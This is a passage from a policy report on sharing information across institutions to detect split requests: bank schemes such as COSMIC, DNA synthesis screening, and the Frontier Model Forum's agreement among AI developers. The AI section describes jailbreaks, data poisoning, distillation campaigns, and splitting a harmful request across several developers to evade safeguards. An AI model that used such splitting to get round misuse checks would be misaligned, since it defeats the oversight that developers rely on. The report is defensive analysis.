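Parliament amended the Financial Services and Markets Act in 2023 to make this sharing lawful. According to MAS's *Explanatory Brief for Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Bill 2023*, banks may share information despite restrictions in other laws or in customer contracts, but only to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. The Act also protects banks from civil liability for what they share in good faith and with reasonable care. During the debate, the opposition politician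 Leon Perera asked for clear and prescriptive detailed rules so that banks would know what justified a submission (*On the Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Bill*).

Sharing is still voluntary, although MAS has said it wants to make it compulsory for high-risk cases. Customers have less protection than banks do. An MAS spokesperson told The Straits Times that legitimate transactions should not trigger sharing, but that banks should not tell customers they are on the list, because criminals could then cover their tracks (*New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*). A customer listed by mistake may therefore never find out why a bank has turned them away.

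### COSMIC's first results

The best figures come from the *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. In its first year, COSMIC led to 461 additional suspicious transaction reports, covering more than SGD 1.6 billion (about USD 1.18 billion), and to the closure of 1,152 accounts. Information shared on the platform directly exposed two suspicious networks, and MAS and the banks found several more through further checks.

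FATF concluded that COSMIC had significantly improved the banks' ability to detect bad actors. FATF is independent of the scheme, but the counts presumably came from MAS and the banks, since nobody else has the records. The SGD 1.6 billion is the value of what banks reported, not of proven laundering.

The two networks are the most relevant result for splitting, and the 461 reports are less informative. Singapore's financial intelligence unit passed on about 11% of all suspicious transaction reports as intelligence reports, and 17% of those led to a new investigation. At those rates, COSMIC's reports would have led to about nine investigations. The actual number may well be higher, since each report drew on more than one bank's knowledge.

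FATF's review also describes a separate MAS programme that has pushed large and digital banks to improve their own monitoring. In the second quarter of 2024, those banks filed 2,694 reports after using data analytics, up from 270 in the same quarter two years earlier. That is nearly six times what COSMIC added in a year. The two programmes cover different banks and crimes, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a bank can still find a great deal by examining its own records more closely.

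The account closures are harder to interpret. Banks closed about two and a half accounts for every additional report, though one report can concern several accounts. Some closures will have stopped launderers, but others may have affected legitimate firms that banks found easier to drop than to investigate. The figures do not separate the two.

FATF recommended extending COSMIC to more institutions and more kinds of risk. The day the review came out, the government said it would add other major banks and allow sharing in "significant cases", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026). Fintech News Singapore reported that by August, MAS was planning to finish the expansion within two years and was weighing the risk that banks would drop customers unduly. In *MAS Launches COSMIC Platform for FIs to Share Information on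 Customers*, Rajah & Tann had expected the six-bank phase to last about two years from launch. That phase could now last more than four years, and until it ends, a launderer can avoid COSMIC by using a bank outside the six.

### Must somebody already be suspicious?

TMNL routinely combined records from different banks, so it could have revealed the three companies' scheme even if the scheme looked harmless at all four banks. COSMIC cannot do that because, like section 314(b), it depends on at least one bank noticing something first. Once banks have shared information, though, MAS can search it for wider networks.

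To search widely, TMNL processed the payments of a very large number of innocent businesses. Most of them would never have noticed, since their records stayed in coded form and led to no alert. COSMIC exposes far fewer customers, but it names them to competing banks, and they can lose their accounts as a result. Which scheme is more intrusive depends partly on how often each is wrong, and neither has a good public measure of that. European law has in effect treated the breadth of TMNL's search as the more serious problem.

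COSMIC has stronger evidence of results, but TMNL's design was better suited to detecting careful splitting. TMNL's results are much less clear, so its closure is not evidence that pooling ordinary records fails.

Singapore may yet try something closer to the Dutch approach. *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* (Zaidi, 2026) reports that MAS will begin a study for the system in early 2027. If the system searches ordinary payments, it could find schemes that never cross COSMIC's thresholds, but MAS will have to decide how much of innocent customers' banking it may examine.

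## The record of DNA synthesis companies: screening customers and orders

Companies that make DNA to order have worked together on security since 2009, mainly by agreeing on how each should check its own orders. They seldom tell one another about particular customers, and they have nothing like section 314(b) or COSMIC.

Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in November 2009. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026), it now has 36 members, which make DNA or the machines that synthesise it and hold about 80% of the world market. Companies that earn more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis can vote, and smaller companies, universities and non-profits can join as non-voting members. All members commit to following the consortium's Harmonized Screening Protocol, which is not legally binding. Berman notes that there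 is no formal way to enforce it, though many members are large companies that care about their reputations.

### From order to delivery

The consortium adopted the current version of the protocol, 3.0, in September 2024. For example, a university laboratory might order a gene 1,500 base pairs long (a base pair is one "letter" of double-stranded DNA). The maker's software compares the sequence with public collections of known sequences, such as GenBank, and with the consortium's Restricted Pathogen Database, which combines several governments' lists of controlled pathogens and toxins.

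The protocol requires members to screen every sequence of 200 base pairs or more, and set 2026 as the date for lowering that threshold to 50. With a lower threshold, makers can recognise smaller pieces, but they also get more false alarms, because a short stretch of a pathogen's DNA is more likely than a long one to occur in harmless organisms.

The maker also checks the customer. It compares names with government sanctions lists and collects contact details. Under the original protocol, these included the institution, shipping address, phone number and email. If the software flags nothing and the customer passes these checks, the order can go ahead.

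A flagged order goes to a human reviewer. If the sequence could be hazardous, the maker must verify that the customer belongs to a recognised government laboratory, university, industrial laboratory or other research institution. Version 3.0 also recommends checking that the customer seems knowledgeable and consistent (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The maker's staff should know enough to follow the details of the research. Members sell DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers only if the resellers identify the final users.

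If doubts remain, the maker can refuse the order and contact the authorities. In the US, the contact is usually a Weapons of Mass Destruction Coordinator at an FBI field office.

IGSC members must keep every sequence screening result for at least eight years. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommended the same period in 2010, because prosecutors have eight years to charge someone with possessing biological agents for no peaceful purpose. In its 2023 guidance, HHS recommended three years, or up to eight if possible. An investigator looking for related orders could therefore search much further back at an IGSC member than at a company that keeps records for only three years.

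Under this procedure, how closely a maker questions a customer depends on the sequence. US federal guidance works the same way. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025), makers should assess every customer's identity but need to verify that a customer is legitimate only if the order contains a sequence of concern, which has mostly meant DNA characteristic of a regulated pathogen or toxin. A maker therefore has no reason to ask what a piece is for if it looks harmless.

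### What members tell one another

Members mostly share information about sequences. They share the pathogen database, and in 2024 a group of them built a set of test sequences for comparing screening software. Four software developers ran the set through their tools and recorded where the tools agreed, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025). A developer can learn from this comparison that its tool is the only one flagging a particular gene, but not who has been ordering that gene.

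The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) based its report on 2024 workshops where makers, software developers, researchers and officials discussed screening. The report is useful evidence of what makers are willing to do, but much of it is opinion or anecdote.

Version 3.0, as Berman and Epstein and colleagues describe it, sets out what each member does alone. Neither account mentions a duty to tell other members about a refused customer or an order that looks like part of something larger. The IGSC does have a mechanism for sharing information between makers, but EBRC calls it "very rarely used". There seems to be no public count of how often members have used it or of what they found. By contrast, FinCEN can count the reports that cite section 314(b).

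A common screening protocol can reduce the need for companies to share warnings. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes "venue shopping", in which a customer whose order one maker has declined or questioned tries another. If both makers are IGSC members, the second compares the order with the same database and should flag it too, even without a warning from the first. But makers set their own criteria for accepting a flagged order, and some tolerate more risk than others. Without a warning, the second might accept a customer whom the first had good reason to refuse.

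The protocol helps much less when a customer splits an order across companies. If a piece looks harmless to one company, similar pieces will probably look harmless to the others, since they all apply the same check.

Some warning signs would be much stronger evidence if companies compared them. EBRC's participants discussed customers who stop replying when a company asks follow-up questions about a flagged order. Some thought companies should report this as a red flag, since the customer might be looking for a company that asks fewer questions. Others pointed out that customers miss emails, or don't care enough about one sequence in a large order to answer, so one silence is weak evidence either way. These innocent explanations would be much less convincing if the same customer had gone silent at three companies, but each company knows only about its own unanswered email.

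### Could the FBI or another body connect the pieces?

DNA synthesis companies that won't share information with each other may still report customers to the FBI. If three companies report the same customer, the FBI could link the reports. EBRC's participants thought the FBI was in a good position to notice trends across companies' reports, although it has no computer models for finding split orders.

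In practice, the FBI gets an uneven selection of cases. US guidance encourages makers to report suspicious orders but does not require it, except for possible export violations, which they must report to the Commerce Department. *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), by staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, listed the lack of a codified mechanism for alerting officials among the remaining problems. EBRC heard that makers rely largely on intuition and that their reporting habits vary widely. Some also hesitate because even legitimate customers might avoid a company known for reporting people to the FBI.

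To make reporting easier, EBRC suggests that a company unsure about an order could discuss it with the FBI without naming the customer. This may encourage more companies to call, but it makes related orders harder to link. If two companies each describe a worrying order and neither names the customer, the FBI has to work out from the sequences alone whether the same person placed both.

The Bioeconomy Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Bio-ISAC) has DNA makers among its members. EBRC mentions it only as one of several organisations that can help spread good screening practice, and nothing in EBRC's report suggests that makers use it to warn each other about refused customers or suspicious orders.

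Participants also discussed creating a central repository of concerning orders, which could detect sequences split across makers and alert all of them to suspicious customers. They wanted a neutral host, such as a national laboratory, the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, or MITRE, a non-profit that runs a similar service for aviation safety. Makers might trust such a host more than they would trust a competitor or the police, but participants doubted that makers would share information that could compromise their customers' secrets.

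A repository of concerning orders would include only orders that a company had already found suspicious, so it would miss pieces of a split order that no company had flagged. EBRC's participants also considered pooling ordinary orders. They accepted that splitting was a valid concern but gave it low priority because pooling every company's orders would be logistically difficult and customers' confidentiality had to be protected.

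The idea is older than the IGSC. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would investigate orders matching dangerous pathogens, look for related orders at other companies, and contact the seller and law enforcement when it found a suspicious order, as Epstein and colleagues recount. It would have started from a match at one company, so it too was closer to section 314(b) than to TMNL.

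### A test of the industry and the makers' reply

Epstein and colleagues report that in a 2024 test by Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply parts of something that screening should stop them from supplying whole. The IGSC called the test misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that its members had screened the sequences and customers correctly.

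The IGSC's reply is partly convincing. Customer screening exists so that real researchers can buy what they need, and a maker that sells to a well-known laboratory has not obviously made a mistake. The test therefore cannot show how often makers would have supplied a stranger. But the reply covers only each company's decision about its own order. A maker can be right to trust an institution without knowing what the same customer has bought from other makers.

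Screening software has since improved, at least against a different weakness. In October 2025, a team that included Microsoft, two DNA makers and several screening specialists showed that AI could help people design proteins that some screening tools missed. The team also helped develop a software patch, and in a second attempt the tools flagged all but 3% of the malicious orders. The patch and the lower length threshold in the IGSC's protocol both help a maker judge the orders it receives, but neither gives it information about orders placed with other companies.

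### Why makers keep orders to themselves

Confidentiality is the obstacle that comes up most often. Elegen, an IGSC member, tells customers on its website that "Your Sequence Information is Secure and Confidential", directly above its commitment to screen their orders (Elegen's *Biosecurity*). It can keep both promises as long as it does the screening itself. Sending the sequences to other makers so they could look for matching pieces would be very hard to reconcile with the promise of confidentiality.

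Customers have good reasons to want their orders kept confidential. A sequence may be a biotechnology company's unpublished design for an enzyme or a vaccine, and a rival who saw it could learn what the company was working on. A bank that tells another bank about a $9,000 deposit reveals private information about a customer, but not an invention. DNA synthesis companies were already worried about confidentiality in the early 2000s, when Blue Heron Biotech tested one of the first screening programs. The program compared orders with its own database of pathogen sequences, so companies did not have to send customers' orders to an outside database. SecureDNA's encrypted screening is a more recent attempt to solve the same problem.

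Makers are also reluctant to reveal who their customers are. When HHS was writing its 2010 guidance, some commenters asked for a list of approved customers, which would have saved makers from repeating each other's checks. HHS judged the list impractical, partly because makers would have to share their customer lists. A list of *refused* customers would be shorter and reveal less about a company's regular business. But a maker might refuse a small laboratory for poor paperwork, and if every other maker treated that refusal as a warning, the laboratory could find it hard to buy DNA anywhere.

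Companies also have a financial incentive to limit checking and sharing. EBRC notes that thorough customer checks reduce a company's profit on each order and can annoy the customer. A company that pays staff to answer competitors' questions bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to the public. DNA synthesis companies also have no equivalent of the safe harbor that protects American banks. Seltzer and colleagues warn that a badly designed sharing scheme could expose companies to liability, antitrust risk and competitive disadvantage.

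Even makers willing to link their orders would have trouble doing so. In many laboratories, a senior researcher opens one account and gives the login to everyone in the group, so the name on an order may stand for a dozen people. EBRC's participants thought this practice would be extremely difficult to stop, and concluded that makers should verify the main account holder, who would be responsible for knowing which member had ordered what. If two makers found the same name in their records, they might have found one person's split order, or a false match between two students working on unrelated projects.

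EBRC's participants agreed that makers should keep the purchaser's and end user's contact details, the payment account, the shipping address and the sequence for every order, whether or not the software flags it. Payment accounts and addresses could connect orders placed under different names. But each maker probably stores its records in its own way, so EBRC recommends that makers at least be able to export them in a common format.

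Sharing among IGSC members would also leave out the fifth of the market that does not belong to the consortium. Laboratories can also synthesise DNA themselves on benchtop machines, without ordering it from a maker. The 2023 HHS guidance asks manufacturers to sell machines that can produce sequences of concern only to legitimate customers, to build screening into the machines and to log what they produce. Those logs could in principle be compared with orders placed with DNA makers. But commenters on the draft guidance pointed out that a manufacturer would have to track each machine throughout its life. The UK's guidance makes similar recommendations, and Berman finds it unclear how the government plans to enforce them.

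### What governments ask of makers

American guidance has paid more attention to split orders over time. The original, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), recommended screening customers and sequences and following up on any concerns. In 2020, HHS asked for comments on revising it, and some respondents said DNA makers should assess each customer's orders together. The 2023 version recommends considering whether someone could assemble several orders of short DNA into a sequence of concern.

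The White House's 2024 framework would have gone further. It required federally funded researchers to buy only from makers that declared they followed it. These researchers make up roughly three quarters of the US customer base, according to estimates Berman cites, so makers had a strong reason to comply. From October 2026, makers following the framework were to use screening methods that could detect when short sequences in bulk or multiple orders might fit together.

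All of this guidance concerns orders that a single maker receives. Seltzer and colleagues criticise this approach for focusing on individual makers and orders.

It is also unclear how much of the framework still applies. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a revised version within about three months. Berman reads the order as leaving the existing framework in force until then. Epstein and colleagues consider the framework rescinded, which would mean the October 2026 requirement lapsed before it took effect. They reported in June 2026 that no replacement had appeared, and some researchers they spoke to were unsure whether the 2023 HHS guidance still applied.

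The UK published voluntary guidance in October 2024. Under it, makers should verify every customer's identity, ask customers to update their information every 18 months, and keep records of orders for sequences of concern for at least three years. These are also checks for each maker to carry out by itself.

The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, which were still under consideration in June 2026. The proposed EU Biotech Act would require a maker to verify that a customer has a legitimate need for a sequence of concern, refuse any suspicious transaction and report the attempt to a national contact point. Europe could then have something like the American database of SARs, since one office would receive reports from several makers and could notice the same customer in them. But the office would see only attempts that a maker had already found suspicious. If a customer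 approached makers in different countries, the reports might also go to different offices, which would then have to share information.

Two American proposals directly address sharing between DNA synthesis companies. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that officials and industry develop a way for companies to share data so that they can screen for "potentially fraudulent or malicious customers". The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which senators introduced in early 2026, would make screening compulsory. According to Seltzer and colleagues, the rules under it would include screening across companies to detect split orders. If Congress passed the act, companies could no longer cite the difficulty of pooling data as a reason not to address the problem, but someone would still have to decide what data they must share and with whom.

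Seltzer and colleagues propose a network with its own safe harbor. Makers would send it sequences and customer information, and it would analyse them on arrival for split orders and other suspicious behaviour, then alert the makers. The network would be closer to TMNL than to section 314(b), because it could look for patterns across makers before any of them became suspicious. To win makers' trust, it would collect as little data as possible, protect customers' privacy and operate under strict agreements on the use of the information. All six team members work for MITRE, which could benefit if the idea succeeds, since EBRC's participants had named it as a possible host for a repository.

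They acknowledge that the network would need most makers to take part, and that a voluntary scheme would have to offer strong incentives. They also expect the network to provide an estimate of how often people split orders. Without that estimate, makers would have to weigh a definite loss of customer confidentiality against a threat whose frequency nobody has measured.

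## The record of AI developers: what the Frontier Model Forum shares

Six of the largest AI developers have gone further than the DNA makers and signed an agreement on what security information to share. They signed it through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The other two members are Amazon and Meta. According to the FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 28, 2025), it had spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what they could share and what legal protections they needed. Like section 314(b), the agreement is voluntary, so a member can still keep what it discovers to itself.

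### Three kinds of information and nine permitted uses

Members may tell one another about vulnerabilities in their models, including jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, which corrupts the material a model learns from. They may also share information about threats, such as potential attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave. Finally, they may share information about what the FMF calls capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

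Of these, only threats are about people. A company can describe a jailbreak in full without revealing which customer used it.

The agreement also limits what a member may do with information it receives. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* listed nine permitted uses:

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
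|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection and profile threat actors |
| Safe development of models | Train models to close known safety gaps |
| Incident response | Prepare plans for specific threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Study AI safety and enable independent testing |
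| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that detect anomalies, unauthorised access or potential misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

Of the nine permitted uses, threat detection and monitoring matter most for detecting split requests, because they allow a member to profile attackers and look for misuse. But the list does not expressly mention refusing or removing a customer, which section 314(b) allows a bank to do after a warning. A developer could reasonably argue that detecting misuse has little point if it cannot then block the person responsible. A cautious lawyer might still prefer clearer permission, because most of the nine uses are about improving a system.

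The FMF reports that it has built legal and technical systems for exchanging information confidentially while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law. Its public descriptions do not explain how these systems work, including whether a signal goes to every member or only to some, which employees may read it, and how long a recipient may keep it. Any of these could affect whether a developer is willing to send a customer's details.

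### The results so far

After the first year, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 said that members had shared all three kinds of information. It mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which it said had supported members' efforts to make their models safer. In May, the Forum called the first-year results promising and credited the scheme with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

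The FMF has also used the agreement to develop material on *dual-use* prompts, which are questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. The material includes guidance on how models should respond to questions about biology and cybersecurity, and data for testing the models. This is probably the FMF's most relevant work for detecting split requests, because the pieces of a split request are likely to be dual-use questions. Developers that have agreed on which questions need closer review are more likely to notice one of these pieces.

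All of these accounts come from the FMF itself. It has not published how many signals members sent, how many of the six contributed, or how often a signal led a recipient to find something. Section 314(b) and COSMIC at least have public counts of related reports. The FMF has good reasons to keep the contents secret, since anyone could try a published jailbreak, but it could publish totals without revealing any attack.

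In February the FMF planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, meaning those that build the most capable models. In May it added that it was exploring what to share with governments. It has also continued to produce common tools. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported in November that the FMF had proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks, based on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A developer that hears about several jailbreaks can use the scale to decide which to fix first, but the scale doesn't cover who is using them.

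### Would a split request qualify?

Suppose a customer wants help with a task that any developer would refuse, and sends a different harmless-looking part of it to each of three FMF members. Each member sees a paying customer asking the kind of question it answers every day. Could any of them report this under the agreement?

One part of a split request does not clearly fit even the most obvious category, threats, which the FMF defined in February 2026 as "attempts to gain unauthorized access or manipulate frontier AI models". The customer opened an account and pays for it, so the access is authorised, and the question does not try to trick the model. Hiding the question's purpose could count as manipulation, but a developer could apply that reading only if it knew the purpose, which splitting the request conceals.

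Splitting as a *method* fits the agreement much better. The FMF's examples of vulnerabilities include attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and dividing a request is one way to attempt that. If a member's researchers found that splitting defeated their checks, as Isak and Dressman did in their experiments, they could tell the other members. Members could also share information about capabilities of concern, which might help them choose components for a checklist like the one Magnet uses. Every member could then run a better detector, but only on its own customers, and in this example each member has only one piece.

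If the first developer sees the customer ask for the whole task, get a refusal and come back with a fragment, it could plausibly describe that person as a potential threat actor. The agreement would then seem to allow it to share an account identifier or a payment detail. Like sharing under section 314(b), this happens only after suspicion, so it depends on somebody first noticing one piece of the task.

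The FMF's May brief recommends voluntary sharing of near misses, false positives and other worrying signs that are too minor for a formal report to the government. Pieces of a split request would belong in that group, if anywhere. But the brief also warns against burdening members with "low-value noise", meaning information without context or clear relevance. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), written testimony to Congress by FMF executive director Chris Meserole, likewise recommends putting signal ahead of volume. This advice makes sense for jailbreaks, where one good example can be enough to fix a flaw, but it works poorly for split requests because a piece seen alone has little context and no clear relevance.

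This test uses the FMF's public summaries, and the contract may define its terms more broadly or narrowly. Still, none of the summaries describes members comparing customers. The Frontier Model Forum's current overview page, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists the same three categories that the FMF announced in 2025.

### The distillation campaigns

The best public evidence that AI developers have shared information with each other about particular users comes from a dispute over copying. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Adversarial distillation means training on the outputs of a rival's model, against the rival's terms of use.

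On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of distilling its model, Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 13 million to MiniMax. The three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total, an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account.

These campaigns resemble splitting because a single request could look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any business might send. It became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

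Anthropic then had to link the accounts. Those it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company. Metadata from the requests it attributed to Moonshot matched the public profiles of senior staff there. Anthropic compared the timing of the MiniMax campaign with that company's published product plans, and detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

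Anthropic could do most of this alone because it held the records of all 24,000 accounts. But it says that "in some cases" industry partners also provided corroboration, having seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. This is the closest any of these companies comes to describing what the three banks in the cash example would need to do, because somebody must have compared enough detail to conclude that the actors were the same.

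Anthropic does not identify the partners or explain what they compared. It also doesn't say whether any partner had missed the activity until Anthropic asked about it, which is the detail that matters most for detecting split requests. If one had, sharing exposed a piece that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If the partners had already found the campaigns themselves, as the word "corroboration" suggests, sharing only made Anthropic more confident about who was behind them.

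The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* reports that OpenAI also warned Congress that same month that DeepSeek was using increasingly sophisticated methods to extract data from American models. Two companies therefore publicly named DeepSeek within weeks of each other. This makes it a documented case of alleged misuse across several providers' models, although the accusations could have come from separate investigations.

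The accusations deserve some caution because they come from companies describing their competitors. Anthropic also used its announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold those competitors back. The details about payment methods and staff profiles make its account more credible, but outsiders cannot check them.

### How far the case carries over to splitting

Distillation is much easier to notice than a split request. A company needs a great many of Claude's answers to train a model on them, and Anthropic names massive volume and repetition among the hallmarks of a distillation attack. Someone splitting a harmful task across three developers might need only a dozen questions, or four per developer, which is too few for any measure of volume to detect.

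The developers also had a strong motive to cooperate, because they were the victims. US officials estimate that adversarial distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by Bloomberg. When a customer misuses a model to harm somebody else, the developer's reputation may suffer, but the developer has not lost a sale.

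The agreement also covers distillation more clearly than it covers requests from an ordinary paying customer, who has broken no rule about access. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts in question were fraudulent from the start, and using them was plainly unauthorised access.

Linking requests, however, could raise similar problems for distillation and split tasks. The distillers bought access through proxy services, which resell Claude and other companies' models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and its traffic included requests from unrelated customers. If Anthropic had warned other developers about all of that traffic, it would have falsely implicated many people who had nothing to do with distillation. The same could happen to innocent customers who share a reseller with someone splitting a harmful task.

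Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists signals that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, suggested developers could exchange to combat distillation: account indicators, the networks that requests come from, patterns of behaviour, and hashed prompts. Hashing converts a prompt into a short code, so two companies can discover that they received the same text without showing it to each other.

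The first two would also help detect split requests, since a customer who used the same payment card or network at three developers would leave the same trace at each. Hashes would be nearly useless, because changing one word produces a different code with an ordinary hash, and the pieces of a split request are different questions anyway. Developers would instead have to compare what the questions were about.

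### What the members had and had not discussed

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation. It relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Anthropic had already announced in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities, but the announcement did not mention the Forum.

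Meserole made the cooperation sound more limited when he testified to a House subcommittee on June 4. He said the information needed to counter distillation was spread across many companies. According to Hendrix's (2026) transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, he then said the FMF had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said of how to counter it, "We have not had a conversation".

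Just Security says more bluntly that American companies are not working together to stop distillation because they fear antitrust law. Its writers have a stake in the argument because they developed an earlier legislative proposal on the subject and support a bill introduced in July 2026 to protect such cooperation.

These accounts are consistent if members tell one another what distillation traffic looks like, or which accounts it comes from, and then each decide alone how to respond. They had not discussed a joint response, such as all refusing the same customer. Meserole was speaking only for the FMF, so two members could have gone further in private.

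Sharing signals and then acting separately might be enough to counter splitting. If the second and third developers learned that the first suspected a customer, each could review its own records and close the account without a joint decision. The members' caution is a harder problem. They were this cautious about a case with obvious culprits, millions of exchanges and their own revenue at stake, and Meserole's testimony gives little reason to think they would be bolder about a customer who had asked each of them a few ordinary questions.

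There is also little evidence that sharing has stopped distillation. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said Moonshot distilled Fable, a newer Anthropic model, to develop Kimi K3. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model again after Anthropic had caught and publicly named it. An individual who has not been publicly named would presumably find it easier to return.

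### Public reports and shared infrastructure

Developers can also warn each other in public. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told the same hearing that Google publishes a quarterly report on how attackers try to abuse AI. OpenAI also publishes threat reports. The FMF's first announcement mentions arranging for researchers at other member companies to hear about the lessons of those reports, and about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published. Members were therefore sharing warnings by early 2025, but the announcement describes them as lessons, which need not identify anyone.

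Public reports are a good way to spread knowledge of a tactic because they also reach companies outside the FMF. But they reach the attackers too, who learn what the developer noticed, and a developer can hardly publish a customer's payment details based only on suspicion. This makes public reports a poor way to find out whether two companies have the same customer.

Joyce described taking down infrastructure that threat actors share, which does not require companies to compare customers. In January, Google took down IPIDEA, a residential proxy network that hid the origin of traffic by routing it through home internet connections. More than 500 threat actors had been using it for distillation and to conceal other activity. Removing it would have disrupted them at every developer they were targeting, whether or not those developers exchanged signals. Joyce urged companies to go beyond sharing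 intelligence and carry out more of these takedowns. They work against groups that depend on common infrastructure, but someone asking a dozen questions from a few personal accounts may not need it.

### The White House accord and government channels

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection in the two-page text. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

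Each layer concerns how a company controls its own models. Even if an auditor established that a developer's misuse detection works as intended, the detection would cover only that developer's customers. Mascellino mentions no commitment to pass on warnings about customers, and the accord creates no new legal requirements.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, and they could use those meetings to discuss sharing. The meetings would include xAI and Nvidia, which signed the accord but do not belong to the FMF. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the FMF but did not sign. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are also planning their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. A common standard could require developers to keep records that others can search,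 which would make split requests easier to link, but someone would still have to send the signals.

Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* describes a government service, launched in July 2026, that uses AI to help agencies and businesses find and patch software weaknesses. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes what seems to be the same initiative as a formal group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about such weaknesses. A water company might learn through it that its software has a flaw, but information about flaws would not show a developer that one of its customers is also putting questions to a rival.

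Other proposals are mostly about protecting AI companies. In August, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a call to give the industry the same status as other critical sectors, with the federal cybersecurity agency CISA leading the defence of models and data centres. In April, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would direct the government to identify, punish and deter adversarial distillation (CNAS, 2026). Meserole advised Congress to build on existing channels, such as the information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) through which companies in one industry exchange security warnings, before creating new ones.

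In November, a federal AI task force considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to a Reuters story relayed in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A targeted bank may see much of the finished attack, however many models the attacker used to make it. Investigators could take that evidence to each developer and ask who had requested the parts. This would come too late for the first victim, but it would give developers a specific combination of requests to look for, which they could not have identified from any single customer's questions.

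## Experiments that compare pooled with separate monitoring

The records of TMNL and COSMIC do not show how much pooling adds to what each institution would find alone. Researchers have tested this on invented bank payments and, more recently, on simulated misuse of AI models.

### Project Aurora

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) used two months of invented payments among 155,250 people and businesses with accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries. The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, is owned by central banks. The project's designers matched the payments to real statistics and added laundering schemes lasting up to 14 days each. Some schemes passed money through layers of accounts at different institutions. Others began much like the $27,000 example, with cash deposits below a reporting threshold, and then moved the money on.

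The Hub searched these payments at three levels, first using only each institution's own transactions, then all the transactions in one country, and finally the transactions from all six countries together. At each level the Hub tried a set of fixed rules, like those most banks use, and four machine-learning models. The best model was a graph neural network, which learns from the pattern of payments between accounts as well as from each account's own behaviour.

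The Hub then repeated the search with privacy protections. It encrypted the account identifiers and added random noise to the payment details before pooling them. It also tried federated learning, in which each institution trains a common model on its own payment records and shares only the resulting adjustments to the model.

| Who sees the payments | Launderers found | Cut in false alarms |
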